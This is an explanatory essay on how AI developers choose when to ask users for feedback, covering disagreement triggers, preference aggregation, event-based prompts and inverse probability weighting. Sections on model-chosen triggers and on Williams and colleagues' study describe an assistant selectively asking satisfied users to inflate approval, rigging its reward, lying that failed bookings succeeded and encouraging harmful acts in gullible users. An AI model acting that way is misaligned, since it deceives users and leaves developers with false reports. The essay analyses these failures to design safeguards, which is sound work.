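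The requests also go to fewer people. With the asking probabilities above, someone who has 100 easy conversations a month receives one request on average, and someone who has 100 hard ones receives 20. If the model is uncertain because it has seen few conversations in a user's language, speakers of that language get most of the interruptions, and the developer loses the most useful answers if they stop responding.

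## Ask when judges disagree

Suppose an assistant drafts two letters for the tenant, and two of three judges prefer the first. Under a disagreement trigger, this split is a reason to ask the user. The user's answer can settle different questions depending on who the judges are.

| Judges | How to measure their disagreement | What more answers can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one reward model | Variance of their predictions | Which copies predict users' choices correctly |
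| Different automated judges | How often they pick different winners | Which judge matches users on this kind of reply |
| People | Share who choose each reply | How large each camp is, but not which one is right |

Copies of a model can agree about a pair that divides people, or split over a pair on which every user would agree.

### Copies of one reward model

Asking where models disagree is called *query by committee*. *Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) illustrates it with a guessing game. One player picks a number between 0 and 1, and the other proposes numbers and hears "higher" or "lower". Ten random proposals narrow the range only to about a sixth on average, because more and more of them fall where the answer is already known. Halving the remaining range each time narrows it to about a thousandth in ten proposals.

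Nobody can compute the halfway point for a neural network. Seung and colleagues therefore train several models on the same answers and look for a question on which half of them predict yes and half predict no. For the guessing game and a simple one-layer network, the error falls exponentially with the number of questions. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) shows that two models are enough to get this exponential fall, as long as the average information from each question stays above some minimum.

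The 1992 analysis by Seung and colleagues assumes that every answer is correct and that one rule explains them all, but users' ratings meet neither assumption. In the guessing game, a single wrong "higher" makes the player discard the half of the range that contains the number.

With a committee of reward models, the simplest disagreement score is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of copies that predict a win for the first reply. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) uses this score. With three copies, a two-to-one split scores 0.22 and a unanimous vote scores 0. But counting votes ignores how confident the copies are, so predicted probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 get the same score as 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05. Gleave and Irving used the variance of the probabilities, which is about 0.0001 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

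Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a committee of three reward models in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, an early demonstration of learning from human comparisons. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the better clip. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. The team also ran the system with randomly chosen pairs for comparison. By Gleave and Irving's count, the committee improved performance in about three quarters of the tasks, but it made performance worse in some.

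The test used simulated answers that always matched the task's true score, so the failures can't be due to careless answers or differences between people. Christiano and colleagues call their rule a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose questions by the expected value of the answer.

Later robotics research is more favourable to this method. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses committee disagreement in all its experiments because it had reliably produced the best results in an earlier comparison by Lee and colleagues. The language reward models that Gleave and Irving tested were probably too alike for a committee to help. Researchers usually train robotics reward models from scratch, so the copies can differ more.

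### Different automated judges

A developer may have several automated judges, such as reward models trained on different data and language models prompted to compare two replies. Their raw scores are hard to compare because each judge uses the scale differently. If one judge gives the tenant's two letters 9 and 8 and another gives them 6 and 4, the scores are far apart, but both rate the first letter higher. Counting how often the judges pick different winners is a safer measure of disagreement.

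When judges disagree, the user's answer shows which one was right about that user. After enough answers, the developer learns which judge to trust for each kind of task, such as writing legal letters or recipes.

This trigger doesn't fire when the judges share a bias. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs of replies on which human annotators disagreed and in which one reply complied with a request while the other refused. A language model judge preferred the compliant reply in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. If a developer's other judges share this preference, they will mostly agree on a question that divides people. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how common the preference is among judges.

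### People

A conversation with an assistant normally has one user, so nobody else judges the same reply. To measure how much people disagree, a developer can pay several annotators to compare the same pair of replies, or show the pair to several users who asked the same question.

Small panels often miss minority views. If 5% of people prefer the second letter, there is an 86% chance that three randomly chosen annotators will all pick the first. Even if 20% prefer the second, the panel will be unanimous about half the time. And a panel can't reveal a minority view if the developer recruits no one who holds it.

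A 60–40 split can also arise in two ways. Perhaps 60% of people always choose the first letter and 40% always choose the second, or perhaps everyone slightly prefers the first and picks it six times out of ten. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs a second answer from the same people. In the first case everyone repeats their choice, and in the second only 52% do, provided they aren't relying on memory of their first answer. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines how many repetitions a developer needs to rank models by their average benefit to users. According to the paper, the usual Bradley-Terry fit treats differences between users as noise around a shared ranking.

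### The choice of pairs can decide which reply wins

Suppose the assistant can write three letters to the landlord. Letter A threatens legal action. Letter B is polite. Letter C is the same as B but gets a deadline wrong. All the tenants prefer B to C, but 60% rank A first, while the other 40% dislike threats so much that they rank it last.

If the developer collects 1,000 answers about each pair, A beats B by 600 to 400, A beats C by 600 to 400, and B beats C by 1,000 to 0. A trigger based on disagreement between people gives the pair B–C a score of zero, so the software never asks about it. These are the Bradley-Terry scores in each case, with A's set to 0 because only differences matter:

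| Letter | All pairs equally often | B–C never |
|---|---|---|
| A (firm) | 0 | 0 |
| B (polite) | 0.31 | −0.41 |
| C (polite, wrong deadline) | −1.24 | −0.41 |

With all three pairs in the data, B ranks first. Without the B–C pair, A ranks first, and B ties with C even though every tenant prefers B to C. Training on the scores from the incomplete data would teach the assistant to threaten landlords, and would not teach it to prefer the right deadline to the wrong one.

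The reversal happens because three scores can't reproduce all three results. B always beats C, so B's score should be far above C's, but A's should be only slightly above both. The fitted scores predict that 58% of tenants prefer B to A, when 60% prefer A to B. Without B–C, the scores fit the remaining results exactly. A also comes first whenever the software still asks about B–C but does so less than a third as often as about each of the other pairs.

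This is selection on features, and every share in the log is correct. A larger network wouldn't help, because the formula would still give each letter a single score.

### Preference learning as a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains why B wins when the developer asks about all pairs equally. It proves that a Bradley-Terry fit to answers from a mixed population ranks replies by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the alternatives. For A this is (60% + 60%)/2 = 60%, for B it is (40% + 100%)/2 = 70%, and for C it is 20%. B wins because everyone prefers it to C, even though a majority prefers A to either alternative.

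Whether B *should* win depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% would rate A at 10 and B at 9, while the 40% would rate A at 0 and B at 10. B's average is 9.4 and A's is 6. But if the 60% rated A at 10 and B at 1, and the 40% rated A at 8 and B at 10, A would average 9.2 and B 4.6. If people always choose the letter they rate higher, both populations choose between A and B in the same proportions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average ratings from such choices, even with unlimited data.

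The proof of the Borda result assumes that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random, which a disagreement trigger doesn't do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, see no obvious way to extend the result to arbitrary choices of pairs. They study how far the average benefit to users can fall below the best achievable. Suppose a user chooses the worst possible reply over the best 1% of the time. If the developer draws the two replies in each pair independently, and training is free to move the assistant far from its starting point, their bound guarantees that standard RLHF achieves at least about 18% of the best possible average benefit. If the choice of one reply depends on the other, they show that some cases have no such guarantee. These are worst cases constructed for a proof, so they don't show how much a typical disagreement trigger reduces the average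 benefit.

The same paper recommends *Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains an assistant so that no alternative beats it in head-to-head votes. It guarantees about 43% of the best average rating, whichever pairs the developer favours, as long as every pair has some chance of selection. In the letters example, it picks A however rarely the software asks about B–C. The result is therefore stable, but A would still be a poor choice for the first population above, where B has the higher average rating.

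Near-duplicate replies can also change which reply wins. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding copies of a reply can substantially change the scores that standard training learns. If the assistant writes four nearly identical firm letters, B and C, and the developer asks about all pairs equally, each firm letter wins 54% of its comparisons on average and B wins 52%. The firm letters now come first, although no tenant has changed their mind. The paper proposes giving similar replies less weight. In a test on answers to one prompt, with language models as annotators, duplicates affected the weighted version much less than the standard one.

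People can also benefit from lying in a Borda count. If slightly more than a third of the tenants who prefer A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average drops below 60% and A wins. An organised group could do this with comparisons, much as the Bible campaigners did with votes.

### Why people disagree

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of replies. Most of the prompts came from real users. They counted a pair as *diverging* if annotators preferred different replies and at least one preference was more than slight. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

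The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely reasons for disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one example, someone asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the replies were 356 and 53 words long. Other frequent reasons were formatting (20% and 32%) and ambiguous requests (20% and 22%). Errors in a reply, which annotators might miss or weigh differently, were a factor in 14% and 24%.

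Each reason for disagreement calls for a different response. Someone needs to check a factual error, and more votes won't help much. If judges disagree about length, a setting could let users choose. The person who wrote an ambiguous request usually knows what they meant, so they could easily judge a reply that annotators may disagree about. A choice between two replies doesn't show which case applies. A feedback request triggered by disagreement should therefore also ask for a reason, although the extra effort will probably lower the response rate.

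### What reward models do with divided opinion

Many developers reduce several annotators' answers to a majority vote before training, which turns a 60–40 split into a unanimous win. In the letters example this changes the winner again. A now beats B and C every time, so it comes first even if the developer asks about all pairs equally.

Zhang and colleagues found that their Bradley-Terry models predicted similarly large reward gaps for pairs on which annotators disagreed and pairs on which they agreed, even when trained on every answer instead of the majority vote. They also tested whether a small gap could identify pairs with substantial disagreement, using a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Standard reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

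The earlier warning that an entropy trigger keeps selecting pairs on which people are split applies only if the model has learned that they are split. These models often predicted a clear winner instead.

Zhang and colleagues were better able to detect divisive pairs with models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. The best models scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. The MultiPref model was as good as a standard one at predicting which reply people preferred, while the HelpSteer2 model was slightly worse. These scores are still low, so a trigger based on the models would miss many divisive pairs and select many that aren't divisive.

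### Contested questions and unanimous ones

The best argument for a disagreement trigger is that it can reveal needs that an average hides. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. An assistant trained on their choices mentions the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but could cost a poorer student a lot of money. A developer who looks for split opinions is more likely to notice the problem.

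But collecting more votes on the same question won't fix it, because most users will still prefer to leave the grant out. The developer has to use the disagreement another way, such as by having the assistant ask about income or mention the grant to everyone.

Another option is to have the reward model give contested replies lower scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons, half judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around an assistant's safety training. A standard reward model ranked the harmful reply higher for 25% of these prompts. The figure was 13% for a model that predicted a range of scores for each reply and ranked replies by the bottom of that range. This model was 66% accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 68% for the standard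 model. The researchers created the conflict by mixing two sets of instructions, so the result may not carry over to ordinary differences of opinion. Always choosing the least objectionable reply could also make an assistant bland.

The main drawback of a disagreement trigger is that it makes users look more divided than they are. Suppose 95% of people agree on the better reply in four fifths of all pairs, and only 60% agree in the rest. In a random sample, 12% of answers go against the majority. If the software asks about the pairs with 60% agreement ten times as often as the others, that share rises to 30%. A team that relied on these answers might conclude that users have little in common and build settings for differences that rarely matter.

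The log also contains few answers about what nearly everyone wants. In the letters example, votes for B over C are the only evidence that tenants care about the deadline, even though one more such vote seems to add nothing once the result is clear.

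## Asking after an event, or letting the model decide

A developer can also ask for feedback when a particular event occurs, such as a tool returning an error, the user complaining or asking for the reply again, or a task ending. This requires no measure of uncertainty or disagreement. Software can detect these events easily, and the user probably has an opinion at that moment. But some of these events are more common among dissatisfied users and others are less common, which skews the answers.

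### Which way each event pushes the answers

Suppose again that 80% of users are satisfied, or four for every dissatisfied one. If everyone answers, the ratio of positive to negative answers after an event is

$$4 \times \frac{P(\text{event} \mid \text{satisfied})}{P(\text{event} \mid \text{dissatisfied})}$$

With invented rates, four events give very different pictures of the same assistant:

| Event | Share of satisfied users | Share of dissatisfied users | Satisfaction in the log |
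|---|---|---|---|
| Tool error | 2% | 10% | 44% |
| New reply requested | 3% | 24% | 33% |
| Complaint | 1% | 30% | 12% |
| Task completed | 60% | 15% | 94% |

Asking for feedback after a tool error is selection on features, because the error happens before the user judges the reply. The feedback log fairly represents users who ran into an error, but it contains nobody else. It also misses mistakes that produce no error message, such as a wrong deadline in a letter.

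A request for a new reply usually means that the user disliked the old one, though some users just want another version, such as a second poem. The bias is worse if the software then asks which of the two replies is better. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 tenants prefer a short letter to a long one, and the assistant always shows the short one first. Those 6,000 keep it, so they are never asked to compare the two. Of the other 4,000, 1,000 ask for another version, get the long letter and choose it. The log then contains 1,000 votes for the long letter and none for the short one.

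A user who has just complained has already judged the reply, so asking whether it was helpful adds little. It is more useful to ask what went wrong.

Asking after a completed task biases answers in the opposite direction, making them more positive, because people who gave up are never asked. The answers are also better informed, because people who finish have seen more of the result. In all four cases, the probability of asking is zero when the event doesn't happen, so no weighting can make up for the missing answers.

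### Rating prompts in app stores

App developers usually want high ratings, and they choose when to ask for them. Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* recommends asking "when users are most likely to feel satisfaction" with the app, such as after they complete a level or a task. An app can show Apple's prompt up to three times in 365 days.

Google's *Babbel increases ratings volume by 64% with In-App Review API* describes a language-learning company that followed similar reasoning on Android. Babbel placed its prompt at moments of achievement, such as the end of a lesson, to increase the chance of positive reviews. In the 19 days after the change, its average daily rating was 0.11 stars higher than in the 19 days before, and the number of ratings was 64% higher. The comparison can't separate the effect of asking at those moments from the effect of asking at all.

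Some developers went further and screened their users. AppFollow's *How Apple's new guidelines will affect app average rating* describes pop-ups that asked whether people liked the app. Users who tapped yes were sent to the store. The others got a private feedback form, so their complaints never appeared in public. In March 2020 Apple told developers to use its own prompt and said it would disallow custom ones, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Updated App Store Review Guidelines* (2020). Google tells Android developers not to ask anything before or while the rating card appears, including "Do you like the app?". The Android Developers Blog (2020) explains that "the best feedback is honest and unbiased".

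These rules remove the screening question but still let developers ask at a moment when users are likely to be happy. Developers can also screen users earlier, with a poll. Pendo sells software for studying app users, and its help page *Launch an app store rating request for iOS and Android* suggests polling users first, then grouping the happy ones into a segment and asking them for a store rating.

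Asking too often can lower ratings. In *Urgent*, an August 2026 post on Apple's developer forum, the makers of a Czech timetable app estimate that a rating prompt that kept reappearing brought them dozens of negative reviews complaining about the prompt.

Public reviews also fall under consumer protection law. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule on reviews and testimonials took effect on October 21, 2024. FTC staff write that the rule doesn't specifically prohibit requesting reviews only from customers who seem happy, but that doing so could violate the older and broader FTC Act. They refer to the agency's Endorsement Guides, in which the FTC warns against actions that distort or misrepresent "what consumers think of their products" (quoted by the advertisers' association ANA, 2024). One example in the guides, reported by the National Law Review, is a marketer who polls buyers and then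 invites only the very positive ones to post reviews.

The 2024 rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation that appears on a website or platform for such reviews. Ratings that an AI company keeps for training don't fit that definition. A company that advertised a satisfaction rate based on feedback it requested selectively might still violate the FTC Act.

### Reports that Claude drafts

In Claude Code, the model now picks some of the moments for feedback, whereas in the app stores a person picks them. On July 16, 2026, Claude gained the ability to draft feedback reports, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.212* (2026), a record of software changes. The drafts went into a queue on the user's computer, and Claude didn't mention them during a task.

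The current version is more visible. Anthropic's documentation lists four situations in which Claude drafts a report about Claude Code:

- A tool or command keeps failing.
- Claude can't help with something the user asked for.
- The user points out a mistake, or Claude notices one.
- The user asks Claude to file feedback.

A card with the draft's title then appears above the prompt, and the user can review the draft, send it as written or dismiss it. Nothing reaches Anthropic until the user sends it. Sending from the card leaves out the conversation. On the review screen, where the user can edit the draft, the software includes the conversation by default if it is still available.

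By default, a session shows at most three cards, a limit that Anthropic can change remotely. After that, the user sees only a count of waiting drafts. The queue holds ten drafts, and an eleventh replaces the oldest. Users and their administrators can turn the feature off.

Claude therefore decides at A whether to prompt the user and drafts the answer, and the user decides at R whether to send it. The prompts aren't random, unlike those in Claude Code's session survey. Many users will probably send drafts unchanged, since that takes only two key presses, so the reports may reflect Claude's view of what went wrong more than the user's. Because the triggers mostly concern failures, the reports can help engineers find faults but can't measure satisfaction. The limit on cards also makes a session with ten failures look more like one with three.

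### The incentive to ask satisfied users

A model loses nothing by reporting a failure if nobody scores it on the reports. But if a developer lets the model choose when to ask for ratings and rewards it for high ones, asking after a failure can lower its reward.

Suppose 60% of a model's conversations are about programming, where it correctly predicts 95% approval, and the rest are about law, where it correctly predicts 57.5%. If it asks for feedback in every conversation and everyone answers, recorded approval is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 57.5% = 80%. If it asks only about programming, recorded approval rises to 95%, although its replies are no better. In 10,000 conversations, 2,000 users are dissatisfied and 1,700 of them asked about law, so the developer no longer hears from 85% of the dissatisfied users.

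Even if the model sorts conversations imperfectly, asking in 80% of the programming conversations and 20% of the legal ones, recorded approval is still about 90%. This can happen without any intent. If a model happens to ask for feedback less often in legal conversations and scores higher as a result, training can strengthen the habit.

Whether the incentive exists depends on how the developer computes the score. For 10,000 conversations:

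| Score | Ask everywhere | Ask only about programming |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval | 80% | 95% |
| Approvals minus disapprovals | 6,000 | 5,400 |
| The same, minus 0.2 per request | 4,000 | 4,200 |

Subtracting disapprovals from approvals rewards the model for requesting feedback on legal answers, because slightly more than half of those users approve. But this score also encourages it to ask as often as possible. If the developer adds a penalty for interrupting people, the model again scores higher by not asking about legal answers.

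### Choosing whom to ask in order to get an answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses the general problem of an agent that learns its goal while pursuing it. In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice. The child can ask either parent and treats the first answer as final. Success is easier in banking, so the banker's reward function, $R_B$, gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's, $R_D$, gives 1.

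A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them. The child's learning is uninfluenceable if the parents always agree, because the child gets the same answer whichever parent it asks.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change what it will learn on average. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and $R$ is the reward function it ends up with, then

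$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \pi] \text{ is the same for every } \pi$$

This must hold from every point in the process onwards. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the result is $(R_B + R_D)/2$ on average, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents would disagree, the choice of which one to ask determines the career.

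If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is *riggable*, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if that meant losing 1 point under both reward functions, since the child would still get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father.

An unriggable process can also go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. Each colour still has a 50% chance of being the one whose win is rewarded, so the process stays unriggable. The agent makes the swap because it can then earn its reward by losing on purpose, which is easier than winning.

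An agent can also raise its own score by not asking. In a small simulation, both parents would answer "doctor", and each step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. An agent that asks nobody continues to weight the two reward functions equally. It goes straight for the banker's money and scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 by its own measure. Under the correct reward function, the doctor's, it gets −0.1, when it could have had 0.9. The model that avoids asking about law gains in a similar way, by keeping an answer that would lower its score from being counted.

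Developers usually train a reward model first and then the assistant, so an assistant seldom learns its goal while pursuing it. The problem can still arise over several rounds of deployment and retraining if the assistant's choices in one round determine which ratings the next reward model learns from.

Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what the agent would have learned under a fixed policy, such as always asking the mother. The agent can still talk to the father, but his answer no longer changes the goal. The equivalent for an assistant would be to score it on the ratings it would have received if a fixed random draw had decided when to ask.

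### Paying to see the reward

An agent that chooses when to ask doesn't have to benefit from avoiding bad news. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that sees its reward only if it pays a cost $c$. It tries to maximise

$$\sum_t (R_t - c\,Q_t)$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to see it. Rewards that it doesn't see count in full. By this measure, 8,000 satisfied users are worth 8,000 whether or not anyone asks them. The model has a reason to ask about law only if the answers could help it write better replies, and that is where it has the most room to improve.

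In the simplest version, the agent repeatedly chooses between options whose average rewards are fixed but unknown. Its best strategy is to ask for feedback at first and then stop for good, because an answer that isn't worth asking for now will be worth even less later, when fewer decisions remain.

One more answer rarely changes an agent's choice, so an agent that values answers one at a time stops asking too early. Krueger and colleagues propose estimating how many answers it would take to change the choice, then comparing the total harm from asking for them with the expected loss from committing now. Suppose it would take about 200 answers to make a different style of legal letter look better, and asking for each is as bad as losing 0.05 satisfied users, or 10 in total. If committing now would lose an expected 30 satisfied users over the remaining conversations, the agent should keep asking.

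Which questions are worth asking also depends on the decisions the agent still has to make. Krueger and colleagues note that an agent shouldn't use a query to learn the value of a state it can't avoid, such as the starting position in chess. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes the opposite case, in which the agent should ask everywhere because every reward is relevant to its first choice.

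Stopping for good would be a mistake in a product whose users and tasks keep changing. More seriously, a developer can't compute this objective from the log, which contains rewards only for conversations where the model asked. If the developer trains only on recorded answers, the model again learns to pursue recorded approval. Estimating the missing rewards requires answers that the model didn't choose to collect.

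### Learning whom to please

Language models can learn to exploit differences between users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on feedback from other language models, which played the users and rated its replies.

In each round, the researchers used the highest-rated 1/16 of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated 1/16 as bad ones. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from individual replies labelled good or bad, and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising. The scenarios included therapy-like chats, political questions, bookings, and advice on trying something risky such as gambling.

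Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking scenario, the booking tool failed but the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of booking.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they would approve of encouragement to do something harmful. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to give them such encouragement while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background information that described them as, for example, gullible or dependent. The result also held when the descriptions didn't call them gullible.

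A developer would have trouble noticing this, because if 2% of users go from disapproving to approving, average approval rises by only two points. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were also no different from those of the original model.

The countermeasures helped only partly. Mixing in safety data made little difference, even when it was up to 75% of the training data. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better, but in the booking scenario the assistant learned to discourage people from booking rather than lie to them.

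The researchers simulated the users and designed scenarios where they expected trouble. They argue that the results matter if a small minority of real users would reward such behaviour, which seems likely.

The experiment tested how the assistant pursued approval when it had no say in whom to ask, since the simulated users rated every conversation. The assistant learned to recognise the users who would approve of a harmful reply. A model that chose whom to ask could use a similar skill, but Williams and colleagues didn't test whether it would.

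### Keep the trigger outside the model

A reasonable argument for letting the model choose is that it often has the best evidence of where it failed. It has access to the error messages, and it may detect a wrong deadline that the tenant has no reason to doubt. In the earlier example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, random requests reached about one affected user per million conversations. If the model detects half of the 100 failures in that million and users send a fifth of the reports it drafts, the developer receives ten. But like an uncertainty trigger, this approach misses errors that the model makes with high confidence.

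A developer can let the model flag conversations for engineers to examine without letting it influence its own score. Separate software picks conversations at random for rating requests, and the model can't change the selection. Only ratings from this random sample count towards approval or reward. If the software picks 5% of the 10,000 conversations above, it asks about 300 programming users and 200 legal users. On average, 285 of the programming users and 115 of the legal users approve, so the approval rate is 80% whichever conversations the model flags. The software should make the selection after the model replies, because a model with access to the selection could treat those users differently.

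Moving the trigger outside the model helps less if the trigger depends on something the model controls. If the software asks for feedback whenever the assistant declares a task complete, the assistant can affect who gets asked through which tasks it declares complete. If the software asks only after the assistant reports an error, an assistant that hides a failed booking will never trigger a request. The software should instead detect the failure from the booking system's response.

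A random draw also can't stop a model from manipulating the people who answer. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the assistant had no control over who gave ratings, and it still learned to lie about bookings.

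## Record the asking probabilities and correct for them

The software can choose conversations at random and still ask more often where answers are more useful. The developer can correct for the imbalance afterwards, but only if the log contains each conversation's probability of a request.

### What to log

The software should save a record of every interaction, including those where it didn't ask. Each record needs:

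- the asking probability at the moment of the draw
- the trigger and whatever it depended on, such as the topic or an uncertainty score
- the version of the sampling policy
- the result of the draw, and whether the request actually appeared on the screen
- what the user did next, such as answering, dismissing the request or leaving

Nobody can reliably reconstruct the asking probability later. If it depended on a reward model's uncertainty, it changed each time the developer retrained that model. It also depends on every trigger that can cause a request. If a random trigger fires in 1% of conversations and an uncertainty trigger independently fires in 20% of hard ones, the asking probability for a hard conversation is 1 − 0.99 × 0.8 = 20.8%. Limits on how often the software can ask a user lower the probability. If the software asks in each conversation with a probability of 5% but stops for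 the week after one request, the asking probability for a user's tenth conversation that week is 0.95⁹ × 5%, or about 3.2%.

If a user closes the window before the request appears, counting that as a refusal makes the response rate look too low. Records of conversations without a request show how much traffic each topic has and where the software never asks for feedback.

### Weighting each answer

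In the earlier example of an uncertainty trigger, the software asked in 1% of easy conversations and 20% of hard ones. Everyone answered, and raw satisfaction was 64%, although the true figure was 90.5%. *Inverse probability weighting* counts each answer as one divided by its asking probability, which is 100 for an easy conversation and 5 for a hard one:

| | Answers | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted satisfied |
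|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 100 | 90,000 | 85,500 |
| Hard | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 2,900 | | 100,000 | 90,500 |

This gives 90.5%. In general, for $N$ conversations with asking probabilities $p_i$, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i}{p_i}\,Y_i$$

A satisfied user adds $1/p_i$ to the sum with probability $p_i$ and nothing otherwise, so each satisfied user adds 1 on average. The estimate is therefore right on average for any sampling policy that keeps every $p_i$ above zero, as *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) notes.

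The weights also help check the log, since they should add up to roughly the number of conversations, as they do here. A total far below that suggests some conversations had no chance of a request, or that the recorded probabilities are too high.

Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of $N$ often makes the estimate steadier. Suppose that 930 easy users happen to receive a request instead of 900, and 95% of them are satisfied as before. The weighted number of satisfied users is now 93,350. Dividing by $N$ (100,000) gives 93.4%, while dividing by the sum of the weights (103,000) gives 90.6%. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) notes that this version has a small bias, which was negligible in the paper's tests.

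One of those tests used film ratings and made people less likely to rate films they disliked. It compared two sets of predictions. The first predicted five stars for some one-star films, and the second made the same number of mistakes by predicting five stars for four-star films. The true average error was 0.10 stars for the first set and 0.03 for the second. Measured only on the ratings people chose to give, the errors were 0.01 and 0.17, so the worse set looked much better. Using the known probabilities to weight the ratings recovered the true errors.

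### What the weights cost

Weighted answers carry less information than the same number of equally weighted ones. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*, with weights $w_i$, is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

In a million conversations, the example yields 9,000 easy answers with a weight of 100 and 20,000 hard ones with a weight of 5. The weights add up to 1,000,000 and their squares to 90.5 million. Dividing the square of the first sum by the second gives about 11,000, so the 29,000 answers are about as precise as 11,000 equally weighted ones. This rule assumes that judgements vary equally in both groups. Here the users in easy conversations, whose answers carry the most weight, nearly all agree, so for overall satisfaction the equivalent number is about 18,000.

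Asking in 2.9% of all conversations would also have produced 29,000 answers, with an effective sample size of the full 29,000. But only 2,900 of them would have come from hard conversations, instead of 20,000. The developer gives up some precision in the overall figure to learn more about hard conversations.

Very small asking probabilities are the main danger. An answer collected at a probability of 0.01% gets a weight of 10,000, so one careless click can move the result. Developers often cap the weights, which adds some bias but makes the estimate less erratic.

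Uneven asking can also make an estimate more precise if it targets what the developer is measuring. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the chance of picking each case is proportional to the model's error on it, their weighted estimate of the average error is exact, however few cases the developer checks. Nobody knows the errors in advance, but a good guess at where a reward model fails can reduce the number of cases needed to measure its error.

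### Conversations with no chance of a request

Many triggers ask only when some measure, such as uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. Suppose the software handles 100,000 conversations, asking in 20% of the hard ones and never in the easy ones. The log contains 2,000 answers, half of them positive. Each answer gets a weight of 5, so the 1,000 positive answers represent 5,000 satisfied users. Dividing 5,000 by all 100,000 conversations gives 5%, while dividing it by the sum of the weights, 10,000, gives 50%. Without an assumption about the easy conversations, the developer can conclude only that satisfaction is between 5% and 95%.

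Weighting cannot correct for the excluded conversations, because they have no answers to weight. Farquhar and colleagues show that the weighted sum falls short by exactly what the excluded cases would have contributed. Here the shortfall is 85,500 satisfied users out of 100,000 conversations, or 85.5 percentage points.

The remedy is to ask with a probability that depends on the score. The software can ask in 20% of conversations that score above the threshold and 1% of those below it, or let the probability rise smoothly with the score.

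### Weights in training

Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, apply the same weights to training. For each new case, their method computes an asking probability from the case and all earlier answers. It then asks with that probability and stores any answer with a weight of one divided by the probability. Training minimises the weighted error. If the probability never falls below some minimum above zero, the method eventually finds the best model of the type the developer has chosen, even if no model of that type fits the truth.

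This corrects the earlier crude reward model, which learned to reward long replies everywhere. With weights of 100 and 5, the shorter reply's share of wins rises from 42% to 66%, the same share as in a random sample, so the model learns to reward short replies.

Beygelzimer and colleagues keep every candidate model whose weighted error is still close to the best, and ask with a probability equal to the largest gap between any two candidates' errors on the new case. Suppose a model's error is the distance between its predicted probability and the user's choice. The software then asks 5% of the time if the candidates' estimates of the chance that the tenant prefers the short letter range from 70% to 75%, and 80% of the time if they range from 10% to 90%. In their experiments, the method needed substantially fewer answers than random selection.

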